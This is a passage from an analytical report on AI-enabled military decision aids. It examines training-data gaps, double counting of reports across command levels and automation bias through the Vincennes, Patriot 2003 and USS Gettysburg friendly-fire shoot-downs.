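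The destroyer's aid had many examples of other threats, which could have made its error more likely. Shaya tested what happens when most vehicles have training images from the test angle and a few do not. With a 45-degree gap between training and test angles, the networks correctly identified those few 9.0 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent when no vehicle had images from the test angle. The networks mistook most images of those few for the vehicles with better coverage. An aid trained on many harmless swarms may similarly classify an unfamiliar hostile swarm as whatever it most resembles in the training data.

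These percentages do not apply directly to air defence. Choosing among 40 vehicles is harder than separating hostile from harmless tracks, and a track is a moving object rather than a still image. But tracks also have a background, such as a nearby airport or shipping lane, and a classifier could learn to rely on it in the same way.

Evidence from flying objects is more limited. Luo, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *AirGuard*, trained and tested a network that separates drones from birds on 237,600 images, all generated from simulated radar echoes. That test cannot show how well the network would work with a real radar in a new region.

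Changing the sensor does not always harm performance much. In *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (2026), a study of detecting drones by sound, recordings from a second microphone formed a distinct cluster in the model's internal data, but the researchers expected little effect on performance in their setting.

Larger models trained on more radar data still have the problem. Shaya tested SARATR-X, which had already learned from about 180,000 radar images. It scored 16.8 per cent in the new places and relied on the background more than the ordinary network did. In *CrossEarth-SAR* (2026), a much larger model for mapping land from radar images improved on its baseline by 9.5 percentage points when both the region and the radar's polarisation were new, but it still scored only 25.0 per cent on a measure of overlap between its map and the true one.

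### Many tracks, few campaigns

Data are much easier to collect at the tactical level. A radar that tracks 100 aircraft and reports each one's position every 10 seconds produces 864,000 reports a day. But almost all of them describe harmless traffic, and a ship may patrol for years without recording an attack. Even for ordinary drones, a shortage of data sets has held back classification by radar, according to the survey *Securing the Skies* (2025).

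The reports are also less varied than one would expect from their number, because successive reports on one aircraft are nearly identical. If testers shuffle them at random, reports from the same flight end up in both the training and the test data, and the aid gets credit for recognising a flight it has already seen. Shaya kept to the data set's official divisions for a similar reason. To learn how well an aid will perform in a new region, testers have to keep an entire region out of the training data.

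At the theatre level, a whole campaign may provide just one example. Champagne and Hill, in *Simulation validation with historic outcomes*, write that combat tends to be singular, so there are no repeated cases from which to estimate probabilities. Examples are also harder to label, because a ship's crew usually finds out whether a swarm attacked, while a theatre commander who held back interceptors may never learn whether that was the best choice. Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021), in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, argue that theatre commanders rely on broad mental models of war, and that it may be infeasible to turn these into measures an AI could follow.

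Engineers therefore turn to simulation. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, note that simulated data are useful only if they represent reality accurately, which is easier for missiles, planes and ships than for human decisions. A simulator can fly thousands of drone swarms past a destroyer with realistic speeds and radar echoes, but a programmer has to decide which swarms attack. If the programmer assumes that only large ones do, the simulated data will have the same gap as the destroyer's own data, and the aid will pass every test in that simulator.

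### Have campaign models been checked against real wars?

For decades, militaries have used campaign models, such as the American THUNDER and STORM, to plan operations and predict their outcomes, but these models have been poorly checked. In 1980 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described the scientific understanding of conventional warfare as "in a relatively primitive state". More recently, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues relied on a 2022 literature review by Minguela-Castro, Heradio and Cerrada to report that researchers have adequately validated few tactical or operational models apart from those based on physics.

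The Dupuy Institute, an American organisation that studies past battles, also reports that analysts have very rarely validated combat models. It has an interest in saying so, since it builds databases for validation, but its view agrees with the literature review. Its two big campaign databases cover the Second World War land campaigns in the Ardennes and at Kursk. The US Army's Center for Army Analysis used the Ardennes data in one validation effort.

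The institute also describes a check of one model against three historical cases, which it considers more than anyone else had done in 25 years. The model's results for ground combat and close air support matched history. The testers could not validate its treatment of air interdiction (attacks on enemy forces and supplies before they reach the battle). None of this shows how well a model represents a modern missile attack on several bases at once.

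An unvalidated simulation can still help a staff organise a decision or question its assumptions, because officers can dispute the result. But an aid trained on that simulation learns from every outcome as if it were correct, including any that follow from a programmer's guess about the enemy.

### Deciding where an aid belongs

Before using an aid, commanders therefore need to know what its data covered. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) propose that commanders first ask how well-defined the aid's scope is and which uses are appropriate. CSET lists four things to look for.

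One risk is a context shift, where the setting differs meaningfully from the training data. The report's example is a model that finds flooded buildings in images of Houston but might do badly in Germany or Russia. Language models can also have regional biases. The destroyer's crew would ask which waters the swarms in the training data came from, and whether any of those swarms attacked.

Commanders should also separate predictions based on physical laws from those that depend on human choices. An aid can predict far more confidently when a swarm will reach the ship than whether the drones will attack.

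CSET's third concern is an aid that is flexible or has no clear scope, which the report discusses in terms of command levels. A model built for strategic investment decisions may rest on assumptions that make it unsuitable for urgent operational decisions. A tactical aid that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer could mislead a senior commander who lacks the background to spot its errors. Both aids might work well for their original users.

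An aid built for every combatant command has a related weakness. Kapusta and colleagues define assurance as grounds for confidence that a system will work without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope". If that scope is most of the world, testers need data from most of the world, and Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that testing can require more data than is feasible to collect. A navy could instead approve the aid only for the regions its data covers, and extend the approval as it tests the aid elsewhere.

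The last item on CSET's list is uncertainty that no amount of data can remove. Suppose one in three small swarms attacks, and they all look the same on every sensor before the attack. Even a perfect aid could then give the captain only a 33 per cent probability of attack for each swarm, and the captain would still have to decide whether to fire.

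## Two shoot-downs in which higher command approved a mistaken track

The captain of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had to make such a decision on 3 July 1988. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when his crew told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter was approaching. He asked the commander of the US task force in the region to approve an attack, and the commander did. About three minutes later the ship fired two missiles and destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus climbing on a scheduled flight to Dubai. About 290 people died.

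In April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army command centre ordered Patriot missiles fired at what two batteries had reported as an Iraqi missile. The target was a US Navy jet, and the pilot died. In both cases, people at a higher command level approved a mistake because they had little information beyond the reports of the subordinates who had made it.

### One airliner, two track numbers

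The main source on the Vincennes is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. His team used the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony to reconstruct the seven minutes between detection and impact.

The ship's radar picked up the airliner 47 nautical miles (87 kilometres) away, just after it took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield. Vincennes reported it over Link 11, an older data link, as track 4474. The track number then changed to 4131. One sailor said this happened while the aircraft was still more than 30 nautical miles away. Number 4474 later referred to a different aircraft. About two minutes before the launch, an operator selected 4474 for five seconds and got data on a contact 110 nautical miles away, at 11,900 feet.

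A crew member who used the old number could therefore have read the altitude of the wrong aircraft. Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared number 4131 on Link 11, and concluded that the link had not swapped any tracks. A crew member could still have used the old number, and the tapes could not show what the captain and two of his senior officers had selected on their consoles. But the mix-up is a poor explanation for what the crew believed. They remembered an aircraft descending through about 7,800 feet, well below the distant contact, and the sailor who called out the descent gave ranges that matched the airliner.

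### How the crew came to see a fighter

The belief that the aircraft was an F-14 began with an IFF reply. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His IFF unit queried a zone that stayed in place until an operator moved it by hand, so it kept reading replies from around the airfield while the airliner flew towards the ship. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far. The supervisor saw a military code that US intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground could have sent it. The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal circuit, and another crew member labelled the track "F-14" on the large shared display.

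The reports of a descent came later, when the airliner was within about 15 nautical miles. The tactical information coordinator, who was calling out its range and altitude, reported that it was losing height, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone already sure of the situation unconsciously distorts new data to fit. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have mixed up range and altitude, or read out ranges that others took for altitudes. He traced another sailor's memory of 7,800 feet to the airliner's actual altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

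The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed on the report of a descent without checking his console. He explained that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

One officer on Vincennes stood up and called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it. On USS Sides, a frigate about 18 nautical miles away, two crew members identified the aircraft as an Iranian airliner. They later recalled telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of Sides judged that the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention to another one. Sides had just come under the tactical control of Vincennes, but the published timeline, from which censors removed some entries, records no message passing his judgement to Vincennes.

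### What Aegis recorded

Popular accounts often say that Aegis mistook the airliner for a fighter. The tapes contradict this.

| | Vincennes's report after the shoot-down | Aegis recording at missile launch |
|---|---|---|
| Type of aircraft | F-14 | None |
| IFF reply | Military code, Mode II 1100 | Civil-type code only, Mode III 6760 |
| Altitude | 7,800 feet | 12,950 feet |
| Vertical movement | Descending | Climbing |
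| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |

Testimony from Sides supported the recorded code and the climb. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in his review that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. An operator had first marked the track "unknown, assumed enemy", and people then labelled it an F-14.

The system's design still made these mistakes easier to make. The captain's large displays could not show altitude in real time, and no display gave a simple indication of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large displays and a way to make the IFF zone follow the selected track. *Machine Failing* (2024) goes further, arguing that decisions by procurement officials and contractors about software development were central to this accident and three others, though it does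 not deny human error.

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe argued that without the F-14 label the crew would still have treated the track as a possible enemy, since an attacker could disguise itself with a civil code. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the system. The sequence of events partly supports Crist's view. The captain had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles, when he already believed the aircraft was an F-14, but he held off because it was emitting no radar signals. He fired after hearing it was descending. By then it had also covered half the remaining distance, so he might have fired anyway.

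### What the admiral had to go on

Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force, was on a ship docked in Bahrain. The crew of Vincennes reported an Iranian F-14 at 28 nautical miles and said they would fire at 20 unless it turned away. Less agreed but told them to warn the aircraft first, which they had already begun to do on two distress frequencies. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with the climb to be listening.

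Fogarty lists three things that Less considered: Vincennes had identified the aircraft as an F-14, it had indicated that the aircraft was coming towards the ship, and Less had told Vincennes to warn the aircraft. The first two came from the ship asking for his agreement, and the third was his own instruction. Less had no usable real-time data link, so he could not check the altitude or the IFF code.

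His confidence in the captain and in Aegis also contributed to his decision, according to Fogarty. He was relying on the system's reputation, but its recorded data contradicted the report he had received.

Less's headquarters had airline routes and schedules in its operations office, but nobody had plotted them in the room where he was working. They might have prompted a question, but they were weak evidence. The flight left 27 minutes late, and the identification supervisor on Vincennes had consulted a schedule without recognising the flight. Fogarty judged that Less, given the information he had, was right to agree. Less's approval supported the captain and repeated the requirement to warn, but it added no evidence about the aircraft.

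After the missiles hit, the error passed up the chain of command. About half an hour later, Less's headquarters reported that Vincennes had shot down an Iranian F-14, and gave its altitude, speed and IFF code. Crowe then told the public that the aircraft had been diving, that it was flying at more than 500 miles per hour and that it was outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his statement with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all three claims.

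### Two batteries and a coordination centre

In the 2003 Patriot case, more people could see the aircraft. On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were passing near Karbala in central Iraq on their way back to their carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the sequence of events from a summary that Central Command released.

First, a Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and notified the Information Coordination Center, the battalion-level post that directs several batteries. The centre designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, also mistook the jet for a missile. Its crew decided the missile was heading for them and the unit they were defending. According to the summary, the reports made the operators at all three places "increasingly confident that they were all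 detecting the same hostile missile". The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The centre had more than one report, unlike Less. But both batteries used the same type of radar and classification software, so whatever made the jet look like a missile to one could have done the same to the other. The second crew may also have seen the centre's missile label before making its own judgement. Central Command did not settle this in the summary, or explain how anyone confused a jet with a much faster missile.

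### How one report becomes two

When a report carries more weight than in the earlier example of double counting, a single repetition can create false confidence. Suppose that 2 per cent of the tracks near a battery are hostile missiles, so the odds that a given track is hostile are 1 to 49. The battery's aid reports 90 per cent of missiles as missiles, but also 3 per cent of friendly aircraft. A "missile" report is therefore 30 times as likely for a missile as for an aircraft, and multiplies the odds by 30:

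(1 ÷ 49) × 30 = 30 ÷ 49, a probability of 30 ÷ 79, or 38 per cent

The battery sends its report to the battalion. If the staff there, or their software, treat it as new evidence, they multiply by 30 again:

(30 ÷ 49) × 30 = 900 ÷ 49, a probability of 900 ÷ 949, or 95 per cent

Nobody has looked at the aircraft a second time, yet a commander who considers the two possible errors equally bad should hold fire at 38 per cent and shoot at 95. Fusion rules that track each report's source can prevent this.

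An approval can mislead in the same way. Suppose the battalion's staff have no other source of information and approve 95 of every 100 such reports, whether the track is a missile or an aircraft. Their approval multiplies the odds by 95 ÷ 95, or 1, so the probability stays at 38 per cent. A battery crew that takes the approval as confirmation will overestimate it. To raise the probability, the staff would have to approve true reports more often than false ones, which requires information the battery lacks, such as a flight plan or data from another sensor.

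A second battery with its own radar falls somewhere in between. If its errors were independent of the first battery's, its report would multiply the odds by another 30. But suppose that, because the two batteries have the same software, the second also mistakes for missiles half of the friendly aircraft that the first does. If the second battery still detects 90 per cent of missiles, its report multiplies the odds by only 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8. The two reports together give odds of 54 to 49, a probability of 52 per cent. The staff should be somewhat more confident after the second report, but far less than the 95 per cent that independent errors would justify.

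These figures are invented, and nobody has published the actual figures for the F/A-18 shoot-down. The summary shows that repeated reports raised the operators' confidence, but not that anyone counted the first battery's report twice.

### A battery on its own

Ten days earlier, at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, another Patriot battery had shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The battery fired without approval from higher command, and both of the aircraft's crew died. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

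The battery's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the display showed it coming straight at the crew. They queried it by IFF and got no reply. They then fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The software classified missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world. The inquiry found these criteria far too broad and thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The destroyer's aid in the hazard study by Cruz and colleagues had a similar problem, because its engineers built it for use in every region and it failed in one of them.

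Two faults in IFF also contributed. The Tornado's equipment had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not indicate, so it could not send the encrypted reply that would have prevented the attack. The battery could also have checked the unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and its crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought this isolation might have made the codes harder to get.

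It also thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. In that case, a higher command level could have supplied evidence that the battery lacked. In the F/A-18 case, the link to a higher level worked, but the people there accepted the battery's label. A link to headquarters helps only if staff there have further evidence and use it.

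Sources disagree about how long the crew had. The inquiry put it at about one minute and found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds for the decision. The two figures may measure different intervals. A crew with a minute might have been able to call the neighbouring battery, but in 10 seconds it could hardly have done more than accept or reject the classification.

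US Central Command also investigated. It found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired within the rules and in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### Missiles that were not there

Patriot crews saw other false missile tracks during the same campaign. *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) gives an account by Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a battery. He described operators' screens showing incoming ballistic missiles that were really friendly aircraft, or nothing at all. On 24 March a battery's radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot fired first and hit the radar without injuring anyone. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reports that the crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover.

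The problem had appeared in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot batteries fired at false targets near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, two days before the first real missile attack there. The US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* notes that a wartime Army document recorded the first of these incidents as a Scud interception. Soldiers had no part in the decisions to fire, and units later switched to a manual mode. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot also targeted friendly aircraft in exercises in March 2000 and April 2002.

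Hawley, a human-factors researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the 2003 shoot-downs at the request of an Army general who worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". He found that a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. Later software did not fully fix the problem, and crews' training and procedures did not cover it. Many crews believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

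Hawley traces this to what he calls "undisciplined automation". Designers automated whatever they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators, without finding out whether people could do them. Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army often gave inexperienced soldiers the key positions. By 2003 the crews' main job was to supervise software, but the Army still trained them as if Patriot were much like an older, manually controlled system. In his account, the crews who trusted the false classifications were doing what the Army had taught them.

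The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reached similar conclusions about automation. It described Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that the batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. With two million chances, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two shoot-downs.

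When real missiles are this rare, most alarms can be false, as in the earlier example of a region with few hostile tracks. If the odds were 1 to 4,556, a report that multiplied them by 30 would leave the probability below 1 per cent. The true odds for a particular track could be much higher, because most aircraft never flew near a given battery. A missile's speed should also raise the odds by far more than a factor of 30. Still, a crew expecting mass missile attacks would have started from odds that were too high.

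The board also found that encrypted IFF worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that the different air defence systems did not share a reliable picture of the airspace. The board judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success, with eight confirmed interceptions and one probable. That count is correct but leaves out the mistaken engagements. Hawley includes them and shows that two of the 11 engagements by US batteries, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft.

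### Disputed causes

The evidence does not fully explain why Patriot classified the F/A-18 as a missile. The Defense Science Board wrote that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the 2003 incidents. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reported competing explanations. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, suggested that batteries close together had picked up one another's radar signals, creating false targets that the software matched to real aircraft. Philip Coyle, who had directed the Pentagon's operational testing, blamed the software. Raytheon, the manufacturer, pointed to the board's finding that two of the main problems, identification and the shared air picture, extended beyond Patriot.

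Postol's theory would help to explain the phantom missiles that Riggs described. It is not needed to explain the Tornado shoot-down, because the British inquiry showed that the aircraft's flight path and lack of an IFF reply met the software's criteria. It remains a possible explanation for the F/A-18 shoot-down. If the batteries' radars were interfering with each other, their two reports could have had a common cause, and the coordination centre should have given them little more weight than a single report.

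The accounts also disagree about responsibility. *Machine Failing* attributes the Patriot malfunction to a disconnect between Army users and software contractors, and argues that a better organisational culture in the Army would not have prevented it. Hawley gives much more weight to the Army's culture and training. Both accounts, however, describe engineers and users who failed to share what they knew. Either tighter criteria or a crew that knew the criteria were loose might have been enough to prevent the Tornado shoot-down.

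### What the Army changed

The Army reported changes to hardware, software and tactics. Its new software, Post-Deployment Build 6, addressed many of the faults from Iraq. The Army also tested a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion's command post. If the center proved successful, it would take over firing decisions. Until then, two people in a battery's control van had worked with the battalion's coordination centre to conduct engagements. The new center resembled the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the practices of Aegis crews with the Army's.

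The comparison with Aegis is only partly reassuring, because the Vincennes crew made their mistakes in an Aegis combat information centre. More people and better displays can reduce errors, but a larger team can also repeat one person's mistake. According to Hawley, the Army still had to show that staff in the new centre understood the situation better than a battery's crew did and could decide in time.

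In the operational test of the new software, crews again attacked friendly aircraft too often. As in Iraq, they also lost tracks, matched them wrongly and lost their network connections. The test did not settle whether the new arrangement worked, because the unit had not learned to use it properly beforehand. Army evaluators concluded that the Army's training standard did not prepare operators well enough to use the software. Hawley writes that those requesting its release nevertheless mostly ignored these human problems.

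He also reports improvements, including training that emphasised judgement over drills. The British inquiry led to recommendations that controllers check every aircraft's IFF after take-off and that engineers make the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every type of IFF failure. Such a warning would have let the crew use the existing procedure for aircraft without IFF.

### Which faults a learned classifier would share

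The British inquiry found that the criteria for identifying missiles were too broad. A learned classifier could have the same fault if its training examples included missiles from all over the world but few friendly jets descending to land, and investigators would have no written criteria to read. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that this kind of brittleness and opacity is a design problem rather than an operator problem, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in use.

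A machine-learning aid might have done better than the crew of the Vincennes. The recorded altitude, course and IFF code all fitted an airliner, and fear and fatigue would not have affected an aid that used these data. But the aid would have failed if it had received the false military code from the separate IFF unit and engineers had trained it to weight that code heavily.

Its training data could also have misled it. In the month before the shoot-down, US ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times. Iranian military aircraft accounted for 125 of these challenges and airliners for two. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one air traffic control centre in the area in a single week. Engineers who trained an aid only on the challenged aircraft would teach it that airliners were rare. Fogarty noted a related problem, that the Navy had designed its existing identification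 methods mainly for the open ocean.

The double-counting calculation applies however the software classifies a track. If a learned model gives a track a 38 per cent probability of being hostile and the battalion combines that figure with a copy of itself, the same problem arises. The Tornado crew's isolation, the missing IFF codes and the coordination centre's reliance on the batteries could also occur with learned software.

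Identical aids at two command levels could lead a headquarters to approve a battery's mistake, much as two destroyers with the same aid could repeat one mistake. If the battery and its headquarters run the same model on the same track data, agreement between them adds no evidence that the track is correct. In 1988 Less had only the ship's description of the aircraft, and a second copy of the ship's software would not have helped him if he had entered "F-14, descending" into it.

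## The USS Gettysburg shoot-down of December 2024

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F as it came in to land on the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Its two crew members ejected and survived. The cruiser also narrowly missed a second jet. This happened even though the American warships shared data over several networks and a member of the strike group's staff saw friendly symbols on a supposed missile that Gettysburg was engaging. In 1988 Rear Admiral Less had no live data to check a cruiser's report against.

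According to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, Gettysburg had one of the most modern versions of Aegis in service. The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025, with many passages blacked out. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded a different strike group, oversaw the investigation.

### The night of the shoot-down

Marine Corps Times gives the most precise times, in GMT. It was already early morning on 22 December in the Red Sea when the cruiser fired.

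| Time (GMT, 21 December) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The strike group launches its first attack on Houthi targets in Yemen |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 is down |
| During the evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders reassign strike jets to defend the ships |
| Before 11.25 p.m. | The jets head back to the carrier while the cruiser changes its watch and lands a helicopter |
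| 11.25 p.m. | The cruiser fires at the first F/A-18; a staff officer sees friendly symbols, and a voice on the radio calls "Stop shooting at us" |
| By 11.26 p.m. | The cruiser fires at the second F/A-18 |
| Almost 11.30 p.m. | The strike group's watch officer has still not ordered a ceasefire |

The group faced a real threat that night. According to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, one US official said the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and more drones were reported in the air. The first jet, working as a tanker, had recently refuelled the second. Its crew saw the missile rise from the cruiser and assumed it was aimed at a drone, until it turned towards them.

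The second crew lit their afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. They said the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them and exploded in the water. AP reported that the cruiser stopped this missile shortly before impact, which conflicts with the crew's account. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

### Who was responsible for what

Gettysburg had to defend itself and direct the air defence of the whole strike group, and the same team in its combat information centre worked on both. The U.S. Navy calls the strike-group role "air and missile defense commander", and a Navy notice from 2020 lists an earlier captain of Gettysburg in a similar role for another strike group.

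The carrier launched and recovered the jets, and its air wing wrote the plan for the aircraft that would defend the ships. The admiral commanding the strike group had authority over both ships. A battle watch captain, the admiral's duty officer, could cancel an engagement.

Under this arrangement, which the Navy calls "command by negation", a subordinate acts without asking and a superior intervenes only to stop a mistake. The captain of Vincennes had asked for approval before firing, but here a superior's silence has the same effect as approval. Silence can mean that the staff have checked the track and agree, or that nobody has looked at it.

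Gettysburg's crew took no part in planning the strikes, and the air wing sent its air defence brief to only some of the units involved, without full approval from the air and missile defence commander. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that members of the cruiser's watch did not understand when the strike would happen or how the aircraft would return. When commanders reassigned the strike jets to air defence, the cruiser's captain was surprised and called his superiors to voice concern, so he knew that events were departing from the plan.

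### How the cruiser lost track of its own aircraft

A valid IFF reply should have identified the aircraft as friendly. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators on several intermittent faults, including old replies that stayed on the display and encrypted Mode 5 replies that failed to appear. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites an account that gave an average of 11 breakdowns a day.

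Many people knew that IFF was unreliable. Several of the cruiser's sailors described frequent problems, and the strike group had left them largely unaddressed for weeks. But the sailors on watch when the captain fired did not know that IFF had failed, so they could not warn him.

Link 16 provided a second check, because friendly aircraft use it to broadcast their position and identity. Investigators listed a fault in these messages among the cruiser's deficiencies. The link had been losing its connection for days, and its users almost certainly noticed. On the night of the shoot-down, however, it had been working again for more than two hours when the cruiser fired. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly.

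A third problem was that IFF replies on Gettysburg sometimes failed to match up with tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into a single track. One system could therefore hold a friendly reply while the track in another remained unidentified. According to Business Insider, the Navy had found "significant degradation" early in the deployment in the systems that let the cruiser work with other units, including in identification and mutual tracking. Press accounts of the redacted report do not establish how much of this the captain had in mind when he fired. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an opinion piece written before the report came out, claims that CEC was down that night, that the crew had not reported this, and that a working CEC would have prevented the attack. The published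 findings support a matching fault, but not such certainty about what would have prevented the attack.

The crew had also restricted the cruiser's main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The crew members who arranged this must have known about it, but it is unclear whether anyone reminded the captain. The reduced coverage may have mattered because a track that appears suddenly at short range looks more like a missile than one the crew has followed for an hour does. The E-2D, a radar aircraft, could have filled the gap, but it was having radar trouble.

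The watch was changing during these events. Sailors taking over a console can see the display, but they will not know which parts of it are unreliable unless someone tells them. A poor handover would explain why the new watch did not know about the IFF failure. However, the faults were intermittent, so IFF may have seemed to be working when the watch changed.

The combat information centre also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The display labelled the two jets "unknown", and the team concluded from their other beliefs that the jets were cruise missiles.

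### What others in the strike group could see

At 11.25 the strike group's lawyer, a staff officer, saw "blue tracks", which mark friendly forces, on an object that others had called an anti-ship missile. The radio call from the air came soon afterwards. Other people called for a ceasefire, but the crew on Gettysburg either ignored them or did not hear them. Meanwhile, the carrier's crew were preparing to land the jet that the cruiser's crew took for a missile.

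Investigators concluded that people on watch across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. They also found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. That is a demanding standard, because the second launch came about a minute after the first and the admiral's staff first had to realise what the symbols meant. It is easier to defend for the minutes that followed, when the cruiser had targeted a third aircraft and the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

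The 2003 Patriot operators became more confident as matching reports arrived. In the Red Sea the reports conflicted, but nobody compared the cruiser's track with the friendly symbols in time. Software could make this comparison and raise an alarm whenever one unit engages an object that another unit shows as friendly. It would first have to match both tracks to the same aircraft, however, and track matching between systems was one of the things that failed on Gettysburg.

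### Training, backup and cohesion

The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes: too little integrated training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the strike group.

Before the ships left home, a shortage of tankers on the US East Coast cut a planned ten-day exercise for the whole strike group to two days. One strike group official told investigators that the group never got the chance to find out that something didn't work and try it another way. Gettysburg and Truman then spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart. The cruiser operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shoot-down, and had rejoined the carrier three days before the incident.

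Forceful backup is the Navy's term for a sailor's duty to challenge a doubtful decision and keep pressing until somebody answers. One officer on Vincennes had voiced a doubt, but the sailors on Gettysburg had less reason to object because they believed that IFF and Link 16 were working and that the jets had landed. Forceful backup depends on somebody knowing something the captain doesn't, and that night several of those people were on other ships or in the air.

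The investigators' finding about cohesion was that the commanders responsible for different kinds of warfare and the strike group's staff communicated poorly and too informally. They also thought that physical and psychological strain might have impaired the watch's understanding.

The investigators blamed the captain most. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* quotes their finding that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and reports that they judged it wrong given all the information available to him. Yet they also found that he had little grasp of the situation, that his team could not help him regain it, and that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. The information they counted as available included a good deal that never reached him. Counting it may be a fair way to hold a captain responsible for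 his ship, but it doesn't explain why he didn't receive it.

Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group from its equipment and lack of practice. People at different levels each knew about some of the faults, but nobody had assessed them together.

The accounts differ on how far the equipment was to blame. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, then lists an IFF malfunction and a radar malfunction. The investigators, as quoted by The War Zone, included the poor condition of IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances that made the decision wrong. They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. This resembles automation bias, the acceptance of a machine's output despite evidence against it. The difference is that the crew relied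 on the absence of a friendly label, which a broken system produces as readily as an enemy missile does.

### What the Navy changed

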